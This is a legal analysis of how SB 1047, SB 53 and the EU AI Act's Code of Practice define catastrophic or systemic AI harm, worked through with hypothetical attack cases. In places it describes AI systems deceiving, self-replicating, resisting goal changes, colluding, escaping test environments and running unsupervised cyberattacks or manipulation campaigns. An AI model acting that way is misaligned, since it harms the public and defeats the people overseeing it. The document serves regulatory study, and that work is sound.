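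The committee illustrated the problem with the "significantly more difficult" test using the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot might not have counted, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The bill's author and sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that people could find elsewhere. The June amendments therefore replaced the general test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee admitted this solution was imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI model. The final text addressed that problem by limiting the exclusion to information available from sources other than covered models.

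The old test had the advantage that small amounts of help in two domains could together have satisfied it, because it compared the difficulty of causing the whole harm with and without a covered model. But it also gave developers an easy defense whenever the attackers had another way to do the same damage. After June, the bill's test depended on what the model had contributed to the harm.

The comparison did not disappear completely, because legislators added the word "materially" in August. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, interprets it as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. On that reading, a developer could still argue that the festival bombers would have killed just as many people without the model. But it would have to make that argument about the attack as a whole, and showing that each piece of help was small would not be enough.

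### Could deepfakes have triggered it?

Kilpatrick's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024), a law firm's overview for developers, identifies the catch-all clause as potentially the most concerning part of the definition for companies. Many opponents complained that the bill as a whole was vague. Fortune (2024) lists venture capital firms, startups, open-source organizations and prominent AI researchers among its critics, and reports that developers feared liability for what their customers did with a model. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on the bill's "chillingly vague enforcement regime".

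Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a testing procedure for critical harms. It could have asked chemists to design tests for item A and security researchers for item B, but there is no obvious group of experts in "other grave harms".

In September 2024, a forum user asked *What prevents SB-1047 from triggering on deep fake porn/voice cloning fraud?* The user pointed out that some frauds cause $500 million in damage, and that a jury might put a similar figure on the harm from a model used to make sexual images of thousands of children. Items B and C are easy to rule out if humans run the scheme and do not attack critical infrastructure. Item D is harder to rule out because it does not depend on who runs the scheme or whether it attacks critical infrastructure.

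Supporters had a good argument for reading the clause narrowly. Under a principle called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", judges normally interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the specific items before it. Items A to C describe weapons of mass destruction, attacks on essential systems, and large-scale crimes by poorly supervised AI systems. A voice-cloning fraud that takes small sums from many bank customers is not much like any of them, even if the losses total $500 million.

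Courts also try to avoid interpretations that make other parts of a law pointless. If $500 million in damage were enough by itself to satisfy item D, the legislature would have had no reason to specify critical infrastructure in item B or limited human oversight in item C. "Comparable severity" must therefore require more than comparable cost. On these grounds, a court would probably have excluded ordinary deepfake fraud and most deepfake pornography, however badly they hurt the victims. No court ruled on this because the bill never became law.

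This answer makes it harder to argue that item D would have covered combined pathways. Suppose a human hacker uses a model's vague advice to attack a hospital, and the attack falls outside item B only because the instructions were not "precise". If item D covered the attack anyway, the requirement of precise instructions would have little effect. A judge who used this reasoning to exclude deepfake fraud from item D might also use it to exclude an attack that partly met two items.

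But the argument is weaker when many people have died. Item D compares the severity of harms, and item A treats mass casualties as severe enough regardless of how the model behaved. The festival bombing is also much more like the listed harms than a bank fraud is, because it is a violent attack on the public that kills over a hundred people, so item D would probably have covered it. The fake voice would then have counted as part of the model's contribution, even though a fake voice used only for fraud would not have been enough.

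Legislators could have given developers a clearer limit and still let the clause cover unexpected ways of killing people. For example, they could have set a number for mass casualties or stated that purely financial losses did not count under item D.

### A duty that courts could enforce

The breadth of SB 1047's definition of critical harm mattered because several of the bill's duties depended on it. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of such harm and put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill would have barred them from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

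Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, and it does not require a guarantee. The newsletter article *SB 1047* makes this point in response to a complaint that developers could not tell which safety guidance they had to follow, arguing that they only had to take the care expected of a normal organization in their situation. By the same reasoning, item D would not have required a developer to predict every possible disaster, but it would have required a sensible process for looking beyond the first three items.

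In judging that process, courts would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. No single factor would have been conclusive. A company that had never looked for combined pathways would have had trouble showing that its investigation was rigorous. But if no competitor tested for combinations either, the company could have argued that its practice was normal.

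The state's attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property loss, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to damages.

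Brookings' commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) states that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The bill's text seems less restrictive. It attaches that kind of condition to the large penalties but lists injunctions separately, without the condition. Zvi also reads it as allowing injunctions before any harm. On this reading, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release because of a pathway to harm that combined several risk domains, even if nobody had yet used it.

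SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so a catch-all clause in it would mostly have required developers to add more analysis to their frameworks. Its maximum civil penalty is also much lower, after amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In SB 1047, as in New York's original RAISE Act, the definition could have determined whether a company was allowed to release its model.

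The spring version of the bill had made the problem worse. To make a "positive safety determination" about a model it had not yet trained, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have any hazardous capability, including one that matched the catch-all clause, and certify this under penalty of perjury. Any developer would have found it hard to rule out a category of unnamed threats in advance, though one that could not do so could still train the model under additional safeguards.

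The final duty may have had less practical effect than its critics feared. Brookings points out that existing negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so a company whose carelessness contributed to the festival bombing might have faced lawsuits with or without SB 1047. The bill's more distinctive provisions would have required developers to assess the danger before release and let the state intervene before anyone died.

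### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

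His stated reasons did not include the definition of critical harm, and the message does not mention the catch-all clause, the casualty and damage thresholds, or the complaint that developers could not know what the bill covered. His demand for evidence might count indirectly against the catch-all clause, since it is hard to collect evidence about unnamed harms. He also wrote approvingly of the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". But he agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not ask for a narrower list of harms.

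When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticized its compute threshold most directly and did not mention the catch-all clause. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold but left out the clause.

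## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* contains neither a casualty figure nor a list of model conduct. It defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must:

- be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
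- be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which links the company that builds a model to the businesses that build products on it and to their customers.

Article 3 also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the Act sets no minimum for either. The harm does not have to come from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds that each fall outside SB 53 could together amount to a systemic risk in the EU if frontier capabilities made them possible.

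The AI Act's definition lists the interests that might suffer, such as public safety, but doesn't name any risk domains, so it is open to any combination of them. A chemical release, for example, threatens public safety whether or not the attackers also used hacking to make it worse. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lists four categories of systemic risk that large online platforms must look for.

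The first condition is the hardest for combined pathways to meet, because the model's help in each domain may be unremarkable. Suppose older models can already write persuasive messages and specialist software can already plan a chemical synthesis. A provider (the EU's term for a company that puts a model on the market) could argue that a frontier model offering both creates no risk specific to frontier capabilities. The best reply is that doing many things competently and joining them into one plan can itself be a frontier capability. That reply is stronger when the model coordinates the attack than when people get mediocre help with each part and combine the parts themselves.

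The condition also changes as AI models improve. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. On a literal reading, a capability that was exceptional in 2025 may stop counting as high-impact once much stronger models exist, even if it remains just as dangerous.

### Compute decides who must assess

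The EU AI Act's compute threshold helps determine which models are classed as having systemic risk, but it does not define that risk or affect what counts as harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities falls into the class of "models with systemic risk", and its provider must then assess what harm it could do. The Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the presumption more broadly, stating that models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk.

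Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may contest the classification by arguing that, despite meeting the condition, the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the classification stands.

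A provider making this argument would be unwise to ignore combined pathways, because it has to show that the model presents no systemic risks.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, according to the copy of the annex published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under *Recital 111*, the Commission should assess these criteria together.

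One criterion covers a model's autonomy and its access to tools, and the European Commission says in its guidance that these factors can be decisive. They matter for harms that combine several risk domains because a model that can plan and use tools can more easily combine modest abilities from each domain. A smaller model with these features could therefore come under the Act even if its training compute was well below the threshold.

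### What the Code of Practice asks providers to do

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article's broadest duty is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources". The Act does not say how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers systemic risk.

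The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and others must do so by adequate alternative means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider could complete every step and still face questions about a risk it had overlooked.

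Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, build scenarios for them, analyze them, and decide whether they are acceptable.

#### Identifying the risks

Four "specified systemic risks" go on every provider's list automatically.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | Making it much easier for attackers to get started, or greatly increasing the impact they can achieve |
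| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Finding software flaws automatically, writing code to exploit them, scaling up attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Persuasion, deception and personalized targeting, especially over long conversations |

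The provider must also list other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It then examines each risk on the list and decides whether it is systemic.

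A provider can use this second search to identify harms that fit none of the four specified risks. For example, it could list the festival bombing as a risk to public security, even though the bombing is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and deceiving one crowd is probably not manipulation on the scale that the Code describes.

The specified risks are broader than they sound, because the Code describes them largely by the harm they lead to. Suppose a model helps a group trick a supplier's clerk into shipping a restricted chemical, then helps them turn it into a weapon. The trick would not count as harmful manipulation, because the clerk is not a high-stakes decision-maker. But the chemical risk includes making it much easier to acquire materials, and the Code does not limit the kind of help. The provider can therefore assess the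 trick and the chemistry together under the chemical risk.

#### Building scenarios and analyzing them

Under the Code, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm might happen for each risk it has identified. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", which leaves much to the provider's judgment. A chemical team that writes five scenarios, all involving a lone chemist in a laboratory, might reasonably believe it has complied.

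The analysis has five parts, which may overlap:

- gathering background information, for example from published research, incident records and expert interviews;
- testing the model;
- modelling the pathways by which the harm might occur;
- estimating the probability and severity of the harm;
- monitoring the model once it is on the market.

Some tests must be open-ended and designed to reveal unexpected behavior. Testers must also match the abilities of the attackers in the scenarios and the tools the model is likely to have in use. If the scenarios involve only chemists, the tests will probably show what a chemist could get from the model, but not what a chemist and a hacker could get from it together.

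Unlike SB 53, the Code explicitly requires an estimate of probability, but the estimate can be loose. A provider may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical".

#### Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, the provider can use different criteria only where such tiers would be unsuitable. It must also add a safety margin, partly because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

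The provider then has to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. If any is not, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It can add safeguards, restrict access, or keep the model off the market. It must send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, in a report normally due by the time the model goes on sale.

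The Code's glossary does not define "overall systemic risk", but the phrase seems to require providers at least to consider the separate risks together. Suppose a provider accepts a 1% chance of severe harm from each of the four specified risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is about 3.9%, which might be too high even though each risk was acceptable on its own.

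This calculation would still omit any combined pathway that no team had included, and an estimate of the overall risk would have to cover those too.

### How the Code treats combinations and cascades

The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". Its list of potential sources has three parts:

- 14 capabilities, or things a model can do, such as offensive hacking, weapons-related work, persuasion, long-term planning and using tools;
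- 10 propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as ignoring legal duties, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI models;
- 13 affordances and other factors in the model's surroundings, such as its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

For example, a model might be able to write malicious software, sometimes ignore limits on what it is allowed to do, and have access to the internet. Testing only its ability to write malicious software would give a poor idea of the danger. The Code's list also includes both hacking and weapons-related work as sources of risk, so a pathway that depends on both is a combination of sources in the Code's terms.

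The Code requires providers examining the nature of a risk to consider whether it is "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. In the Code, cascading is one of six "contributing" characteristics, along with others such as speed and irreversibility. A risk does not have to cascade to be systemic, but it must meet the Act's three conditions even if it does.

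The Code's wording fits cascades well, where one systemic risk triggers another, as when a model escapes its operators' control and then attacks a power grid. In the supplier example, the trick and the chemistry both contribute to the same attack, but neither is a systemic risk that triggers another. A provider that looked only for cascades could easily miss such pathways, in which modest contributions combine. The definition of sources covers them better.

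### Whether assessment across the four risks is compulsory

No measure in the Code expressly requires providers to write, or test for, a scenario that combines two of the specified risks. The steps mostly apply to "each" systemic risk. Evaluation teams need domain knowledge of the risk they are testing, and the compulsory tiers apply to one risk at a time. The research center CSET says a provider repeats the process until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks", which a reader could easily take to mean checking them one by one.

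But a provider that ignored combinations entirely would have trouble justifying its conclusion about the overall risk, or showing that it had considered whether each risk could trigger others. The Code also requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It therefore requires providers to consider combinations in reaching their conclusion, but only permits the cross-domain scenarios and tests that would give them good evidence for it.

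This gap is more serious because a provider can skip independent external testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met certain conditions. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, and the wording doesn't seem to require the same reference model for every risk. A new model might therefore match one older model on chemistry and another on hacking, even if no earlier model was as good at both.

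The exemption's conditions could prevent this. The provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk or have other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. A provider that has considered combinations might well fail these conditions, but one that has never looked for them could sincerely believe it meets them.

### Coverage or predictability

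With an open definition, nobody has to predict every disaster. If a new capability makes an unexpected combination of risks possible, the Commission can ask providers about it without new legislation. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Combined pathways are a good example because few people have studied them.

A list of risks makes compliance more predictable. Specialists in each risk can use methods that other experts recognize, and regulators can compare one company's chemical tests with another's. An open definition has the same drawback as SB 1047's catch-all clause, because a regulator could always find another combination of risks after the fact.

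The Code tries to provide both, but the specified risks are likely to get most of the attention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework based mainly on the Code's third draft. It lists the four specified risks under "known unacceptable risks" and describes in a separate part how a company would discover other risks. A company copying that structure would probably assign a team to each of the four risks and leave nobody clearly responsible for the pathways between those risks.

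The experts who led the drafting wanted more predictability about who is covered. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they said they had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggested that the Commission raise the threshold or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities. The Commission has since said it is reviewing the threshold.

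A higher threshold would exempt smaller companies without changing what the remaining providers had to assess. Limiting enforcement to frontier-specific risks could be worse, because providers might then ignore pathways to harm that combine modest abilities.

The case for predictability is strongest for testing, which takes a lot of work. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most kinds of model evaluation, so evaluating every possible pair of risks separately would be a heavy burden. Writing scenarios takes much less work. The AI Office could publish a few cross-domain scenarios for every provider to consider, and require new tests only where a scenario looked plausible. The drafters asked the Office to keep providing guidance as the technology develops.

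### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

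OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign the Code, though refusing did not exempt Meta from the Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one on safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office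 can evaluate a model itself.

*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) reports that the EU asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, for information after their models had attacked other organizations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that some experts think the Act does not apply before a model goes on sale, because it generally exempts research, testing and development until then. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

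The Act's text gives some support to both sides on whether its systemic-risk duties apply before a model goes on the market. Article 3 excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The question matters for harms that combine several risk domains and involve loss of control, since a model could escape and cause harm while its developer was still testing it.

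The duty to report incidents starts far below SB 53's casualty threshold. A single death can be a "serious incident" if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Under the Code, the provider must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The report must describe the chain of events, so it could reveal that risk domains combined in a way the provider had missed. The provider must then use what it learns in later risk assessments.

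The Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on combined risks or found a breach involving one. According to Help Net Security, the Commission publicly describes large-scale harms as the four specified risks plus threats to fundamental rights. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also discussed the domains separately. She told reporters that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now and that biological weapons were a concern for the future.

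The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on October 28, interprets the Code's rules on who within a company should handle the oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of systemic risk. Under the Code, a company can assign ownership to managers of particular research areas or products, which could leave a pathway that combines several risk domains without an owner. The company can avoid this by giving ownership of such pathways to the executive who monitors risk across the company, a role that the Code suggests keeping separate from research and product development.

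## Deciding whether a combined pathway is covered

A developer that has imagined a disaster still has to work out whether each law covers it. Most mistakes come from doing things in the wrong order, so it helps to follow these steps:

1. Decide where the incident begins and ends.
2. Count casualties and damage separately.
3. List everything the model did.
4. Compare each act with each item on the conduct list.
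5. Decide whether the model's help contributed materially to the harm.
6. Apply the exclusions.
7. For the EU AI Act, set the list aside and consider the effects of the harm.

The first six steps work for SB 53 and, with different figures and items, for SB 1047, which never became law but shows how much the wording matters. The answers under SB 53 should also hold in New York and Illinois.

No court appears to have applied any of these definitions, and published analysis covers only a few of the questions. Readings not attributed to a commentator are the author's own.

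### Fixing the incident and counting the harm

The incident's boundaries have to be settled first because they determine which deaths and losses can count toward the total. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all leave the general term "incident" undefined. They also list several unsolved questions: when a single AI incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model.

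Other fields have rules for grouping related harms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to group related computer incidents that have the same root cause, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Insurers also group related claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of a data breach that affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. If the policy has a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because all the lawsuits come from one error and count as one claim.

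These rules suggest a working test for SB 53 that treats several events as one incident if the same decision or the same launch of the model triggered them all. A California court would not have to accept this test. Grouping also serves a different purpose in insurance, where it limits what the insurer pays, whereas under SB 53 it would bring more harm within the law. When it is unclear whether events belong together, an assessor should therefore record the result both with the events grouped and with them counted separately.

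The assessor then needs separate totals for people killed or seriously injured and for property damage. A common error is to add the two together, for example by treating 40 injuries as 80% of a catastrophe and $900 million in damage as another 90%.

### Testing what the model did

An assessor does better to list the model's acts before looking at the conduct list. One who starts from the conduct list will look for weapons help, unsupervised crime and loss of control, and may leave out persuasion or planning. Neither persuasion nor planning satisfies an item on its own, but both can be part of the model's contribution to the harm.

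The assessor should then check each act against every item, whichever team tested for it. Once one act satisfies an item, the assessor can count the harm from the whole incident, subject to a dispute over unlisted routes discussed after the cases. The usual error is to apply the death threshold to each item separately. An assessor who does this asks whether the weapons help alone could kill more than 50 people, then whether the cyberattack alone could, and answers no both times.

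To judge material contribution, the assessor considers all of the model's help together. Summaries of SB 53 often replace "contribute" with "cause". Goodwin describes a risk that use of a model "could cause" the deaths, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes a risk that a model's development or use "will result in" them. Under the statute, the argument that the attackers caused the deaths fails if the model's help was material, but either phrase might lead a developer to think that argument would succeed.

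It is still unsettled how much help counts as material. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the standard ambiguous and asks whether it would cover human error or a design vulnerability. Luskin expects companies to argue for narrow readings in court.

The exclusions can remove part of the model's help and leave the rest. For instance, if the weapons advice repeated public information, the assessor should exclude it and check whether the remaining acts still satisfy an item and contribute to enough harm.

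### Five cases

In each case, we assume that the model is large enough for the law to apply, that the risk is foreseeable and material, and that no exclusion applies unless stated otherwise. Estimating the probability of the risk is a separate problem.

#### Case 1: Weapons help below expert level, and an unsupervised cyberattack

A group makes a chemical weapon with useful, but not expert-level, help from a model. The group also tells the model to disable a city's emergency dispatch system and leaves it to work alone. The group then releases the weapon in the city, and 60 people die. Of these, 35 would have died even with prompt treatment, and 25 die because no ambulance comes.

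On the better reading, SB 53 covers this case. The attack followed one plan, so it is one incident, and 60 deaths exceed the threshold. The help with weapons does not satisfy item A, but the cyberattack satisfies item B because it had "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". All 60 deaths then count because of the word "involving".

The developer's lawyer could argue that the release and the cyberattack were two incidents, or that only the 25 deaths due to the missing ambulances should count. She could also try to exclude the model's help with the weapon by showing that the information was public. The model would then have contributed to only 25 deaths, which is below the threshold.

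SB 1047 would probably have covered the case under item A alone, which did not require the help to be of any particular quality. Coverage would have depended on the terms "materially enabled" and "mass casualties", and a lawyer could dispute whether 60 deaths count as "mass casualties". The cyberattack could also have satisfied item B, since a city's emergency dispatch system is very likely critical infrastructure.

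Under the EU AI Act, the case is a clear threat to public safety. The provider's best argument would be that the risk is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, because older models could have given the same weapons help and ordinary hacking tools could have disabled the dispatch system. That argument is harder to make if the model can carry out the whole cyberattack alone.

#### Case 2: The same attack, with a person directing every step

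Everything is the same except that a member of the group directs each step of the cyberattack. The same 60 people die.

SB 53 no longer covers the case, because item B applies only where there is no meaningful human oversight. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* likewise concludes that the act does not cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, "no matter how large the scale".

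A lawyer for the state could argue that the person's supervision was not "meaningful" if he approved steps he did not understand. That argument fails if he really directed every step. She could also argue under item A that the hacking was expert-level help with the "release" of the weapon. This argument is weak because stopping ambulances makes a release deadlier without helping anyone carry it out. It would be stronger if the model had opened locked doors between the group and the release site.

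A developer could require users to approve each of the model's actions, which might prevent many accidents. But when the user is the attacker, this safeguard protects no one and still takes the scenario outside SB 53's coverage.

SB 1047 would have treated the two cases alike. Its item B applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" a cyberattack, with no condition about supervision. If the model gave only advice, a lawyer could still dispute whether the instructions were precise. The answer under the EU AI Act is also the same, though the provider could now argue that a person, rather than a frontier capability, joined the two parts of the attack.

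#### Case 3: Forty serious injuries and $900 million in damage

A model working without supervision attacks the control systems of a major port. It also sends workers false instructions that lead some of them into danger. Nobody dies, but 40 people are seriously injured and the property damage comes to $900 million.

The cyberattack satisfies item B of SB 53, and the model's contribution is obvious. The case still falls outside the law because "or" separates the casualty and damage thresholds, so the harm must exceed at least one of them on its own. With 40 casualties and $900 million in damage, it exceeds neither the 50-casualty threshold nor the $1 billion threshold.

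A lawyer for the state would do better to challenge the counts than to add them together. If a court counted another 11 workers' injuries as serious, the total would be 51. The statute covers intangible property, so destroyed data might make up the shortfall in damage. The port's lost income would be harder to include because it is not clearly damage to property.

SB 53 is also about risk, so a developer should not dismiss this pathway just because the best guess is 40 injuries. If the same attack could foreseeably injure 60 people during a busier shift, the developer has to consider that case too.

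SB 1047 would have covered the case because $900 million is well over its $500 million threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Item B also referred only to "damage", so lost income would have been more likely to count. The developer's lawyer could argue that losing one port would not have a "debilitating effect" on California.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for casualties or damage, so a provider can consider the injuries and the damage together. The provider should mainly consider whether the model would let people do the same at many ports, even if harm at one port is arguably not a significant impact on the EU market.

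Scoring each category of harm separately can hide how serious an incident is. Gomez and colleagues found this when they tested their own framework on ten incidents. Two of them, involving sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the severity scale had no way to combine the scores.

#### Case 4: Three linked attacks at $400 million each

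A group tells a model to attack a power company, a water utility and a rail operator. Over three weeks, the model tricks employees into revealing their passwords, breaks in without supervision, and destroys $400 million of property at each company, hurting no one.

Each attack alone falls below the damage thresholds in both California texts, but the total of $1.2 billion exceeds both. Under SB 53, coverage depends on whether the attacks count as a "single incident". LawAI warns that deaths through separate channels and at different times might not arise from one incident, and the same reasoning would apply to damage. Gomez and colleagues find no provision in SB 53 for adding incidents together.

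The developer's best argument is that legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed in July, which suggests they did not want to count a campaign as a whole. The state could answer that one instruction set off all three attacks and that the act must be construed liberally.

The facts could settle whether the three attacks are one incident. They look much more like one if the group gave a single instruction and then left the model alone. If the group met after each attack to choose the next target, the attacks look like three incidents, and the developer would also have an argument under item B, because choosing a target is a form of human intervention. SB 53 therefore fits a campaign that a model runs by itself much better than one that people direct.

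SB 1047 would have covered the campaign because item B included a "series of cyberattacks", and the attacks' shared plan makes it hard to deny that they formed a series. The EU definition does not require a single incident, and repeated attacks on essential services are good evidence that a risk can spread "at scale". The provider's main defense would again be that the attacks did not depend on frontier capabilities.

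#### Case 5: Mass manipulation that leads to violence

A political group asks a model to turn the public against the group's rivals. The model runs thousands of online accounts without supervision, adapts its messages to each reader, and urges some readers to attack. A crowd later kills 80 people in one night.

SB 53 probably does not cover this. The death toll is high enough, and a court could treat one night of violence as a single incident, but the law's list of conduct does not include persuasion or manipulation. The final list omits them even though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned in its September analysis that large parts of the population could be highly susceptible to messages spread by chatbots. The analysis described a secret experiment in which chatbots posed as real people on Reddit and tried to change users' minds.

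The state's lawyer would have to rely on item B, which covers unsupervised conduct that "would constitute the crime of murder" if a human had committed it. California law treats a person who encourages a murder as a party to it, so a human who sent these messages might well be guilty. The developer could reply that murder requires a state of mind that nobody knows how to attribute to a model. It could also point out that the California Legislature expressly included "solicitation or aiding and abetting" in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. If the model had only spread fear and never urged violence, item B would be even harder to satisfy. Item C would apply only if the model had evaded the group's control, for example by continuing the campaign after the group tried to stop it.

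SB 1047 could have covered the case under item C, which combined those words with limited human oversight. Kilpatrick notes that the oversight condition made item C harder to meet. If people had directed the campaign, the state could have relied on the catch-all clause, since 80 killings are probably comparable in severity to the listed harms. The developer would have argued that the crowd chose to kill and that the model did not "materially enable" that choice.

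The EU AI Act covers this case more clearly than either California text because it applies to negative effects on public security and on society as a whole. The Code of Practice also lists harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks. A provider could still argue that existing political anger explains the violence, or that older models would have been just as persuasive.

SB 53 would be harder to apply to slower manipulation. Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms with no clear beginning or end "standing conditions," and they include cumulative manipulation in this category. If the same campaign had led to 80 separate killings over three years, nobody could easily point to one incident.

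| Case | SB 53 | SB 1047 | EU AI Act | Words that decide SB 53 | Best argument the other way under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons help below expert level, unsupervised cyberattack, 60 dead | Covered on the better reading | Probably covered | Probably covered | "no meaningful human oversight"; "involving" | Only the 25 deaths due to the cyberattack count |
| 2. The same, with a person directing every step | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | "no meaningful human oversight" | The hacking was expert-level help with the release |
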